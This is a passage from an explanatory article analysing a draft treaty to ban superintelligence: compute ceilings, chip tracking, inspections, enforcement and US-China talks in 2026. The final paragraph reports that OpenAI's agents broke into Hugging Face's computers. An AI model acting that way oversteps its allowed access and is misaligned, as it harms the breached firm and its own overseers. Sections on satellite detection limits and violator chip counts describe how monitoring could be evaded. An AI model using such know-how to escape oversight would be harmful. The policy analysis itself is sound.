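The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

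The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition resembles one in S. 5493 and would be just as hard to test. But under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore count chips and operations, and nobody would have to prove what an unfinished model might do.

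Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 AI chips on its territory, move it into a declared facility and register it. The government would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Companies would still own their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to put it in a larger data centre and use it remotely.

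The research limits would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would class each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited, and governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. That boundary would be hard to apply, because an engineer who finds a way to train a medical model with half the computation has probably also found a way to train a chatbot with less. In the United States, a ban on publishing such a method would also be a prior restraint on speech.

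Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of inspections on request from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also make their own checks.

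The council could call for sanctions or order a violator to give up chips. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a data centre's computers or bomb it, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These "protective actions" could also target countries that had left the treaty or never joined. The draft justifies them by the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it permits a strike to prevent one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries outside it.

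### Tracking chips, finding them and watching them

The draft depends on governments being able to check one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the checks in eight proposals, including this one, by purpose. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI companies use. The paper's principle is that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement.

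| Task | Main measures | Where it breaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop uncontrolled acquisition | Tracking new chips from factory to data centre, refusing sales to outsiders, halting factories that inspectors cannot monitor | Factory controls, once a secret factory can make chips that are good enough |
| Detect capacity outside the regime | Satellite images, electricity records, sales records, informers | Below about 10,000 H100-class chips, when the building stops looking unusual |
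| Prevent escape from the regime | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, controls inside the chips | Telling forbidden work from permitted work, after which inspectors must switch the chips off |

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Thieves could still divert a shipment. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today, but secret production would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break the agreement.

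Inspectors could monitor registered chips in several ways. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work a company had declared and compare the results. Controls built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think robust ones may need two to five years of development. If inspectors had no other way to verify compliance, they could cut the power. This would be effective, but it would also deprive people of the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

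Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. A facility with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about ten megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which would stand out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every facility above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, so 10,000 chips is only a rough estimate of the smallest facility that can be detected.

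Sales records can help investigators find chips that satellites cannot locate. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing the chips for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They did not study how China and the United States would convince each other that their domestic searches had been honest.

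### How few chips a violator would need

An H100-class chip can realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so they reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Sixteen chips would need almost five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume slightly better efficiency and a less precise number format, in which the chip works about twice as fast. The table uses the slower speed.

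| Operations needed | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 50 years | 790 |
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years | 79 |
| 10²³ | 3 days | 6 months | 8 |
| 10²² | 7 hours | 18 days | 1 |

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. A violator willing to wait a year needs 79 chips, a cluster that the draft treaty requires its owner to register. If better methods cut the necessary computation to a third each year, then after about 18 months the violator will need only 16 chips, which are legal to own without registration. Some estimates of progress run as high as a sixtyfold reduction a year, and at that rate the number would fall to 16 in less than five months. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

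Satellites alone could not enforce the limit, even at the start. A hidden facility with 9,000 chips would be slightly too small to stand out in satellite images, but it could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than 100 times the limit. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers to find it.

A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. Breaking that limit within a year would require about 79,000 chips, and a satellite could probably spot a facility that size. But the limit would allow models such as Grok 4, which was trained with about half as much computation. Negotiators would have to choose between a strict limit that a small hidden group could break and a loose one that might permit a dangerous model.

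### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Some governments may want to wait for clearer evidence of danger before they agree to any of this. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether they could still restrain AI if they waited. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, describes 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible. They include chip smuggling, political lobbying, and a war between the United States and China. Four are reversible, six would be difficult to reverse, and five would be almost impossible to reverse.

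Progress in training methods is hard to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a technique that thousands of engineers already know. The creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would also be hard to reverse. Training leaves copies of a model's weights on many machines, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to look for small clusters as well as large data centres.

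Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could greatly help researchers build a more harmful successor. METR's November results on coding and optimisation tasks suggest that some current models may be close to meeting this definition. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because its drafters judged in August 2025 that these could not do much to speed up AI research, a judgement that should now be reassessed.

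The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. If training has become three times as efficient since then, a model trained at the ceiling would match one that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2025, about as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. If training has become sixty times as efficient, the model would match one that took 6 × 10²⁵, more than the largest version of Llama 3.1 took.

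Nobody can say when restraint would become impossible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. Barnett therefore recommends inexpensive steps now. Governments could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips. These steps would not stop any AI development. But the same uncertainty could justify almost any precaution at almost any time, so governments cannot use it to decide how much to spend or how much surveillance to accept.

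### Promises about power that nobody has yet

Even a well-designed treaty would rest on promises about how governments will behave once superintelligence is within reach. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise. If the United States seemed about to build AI that could overwhelm any other country, a rival might attack first. To prevent this, American leaders could promise not to use such AI to threaten a rival's survival, but the rival would need a reason to believe them.

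Governments often make a promise credible by ensuring that they would lose a lot by breaking it. To use invented figures, the prospect of losing $1 trillion in trade and trust would deter a US government that stood to gain $500 billion by breaking this promise, but not one that stood to gain lasting control over its rivals. A government that planned to cheat would gladly make the promise and wait, so its rival would learn very little from the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a promise made between near equals has to hold after one of them becomes far stronger.

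They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions can change. Voters may elect a president with different aims, or the same president may become more ambitious as the opportunity gets closer. Foreign governments would find this hard to predict, since nobody has ever held that much power.

Patell and Guest exclude agreements not to build superintelligence from their study, but both problems would affect such an agreement. A country might obey the treaty for ten years, then reconsider when its scientists discovered a cheap way to build the forbidden system. One solution is to make cheating physically difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either would make withdrawal less tempting,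 but a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch during an unrelated dispute.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme situations. If a rival doubts that AI can give anyone such power, or expects to catch up within a few years, it would need only enough reassurance to make an attack seem not worth the risk.

### Cheating, secret research and concentrated power

Many opponents of a ban expect rivals to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that a country should not stop alone, and estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They argue that a secret project would also endanger the country that ran it, so every government has a reason to comply as long as it can check on the others. This would convince only leaders who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A leader who trusted the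 country's own scientists to control one would think it worth cheating to build it. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology early, but armies gave up little by accepting that ban, and governments would have to give up a great deal under this one.

Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred of them matter most. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they worked, and other countries could offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped answering their email, but they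 would be less likely to notice three unknown researchers testing a new approach on ordinary computers. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power. Their inspectors could veto any medium-sized training run in any member country. The Executive Council could amend the treaty for every member, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a conference every three years. India and France, for example, would have good reason to object. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be much worse. That comparison matters only if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence that people can control. Readers who doubt this will see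 the treaty mainly as creating new powers of surveillance.

The draft allows the council to admit more countries, but since the council decides by consensus, each new member would gain a veto. For 12 years, vetoes have kept the talks on autonomous weapons from producing a treaty.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI training. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, which led to the first AI talks between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system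 to China* (2026) that the two sides kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion, although a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would have to start with chips.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea of a warning channel in Washington on 25 September and also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's term for AI in general, while the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue".

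The presidents differed on regulation. Trump wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should stay "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's phrase is compatible with a ban on superintelligence but does not commit China to one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. These steps resemble the early measures that supporters of a treaty recommend. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between the two governments among the things countries could do immediately, and Barnett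 suggests sharing information about AI capabilities and the locations of large data centres.

The warning channel is still mostly undefined. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese firm's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. They might have to decide before they knew what had happened, since OpenAI took at least a week to discover the Hugging Face breach.
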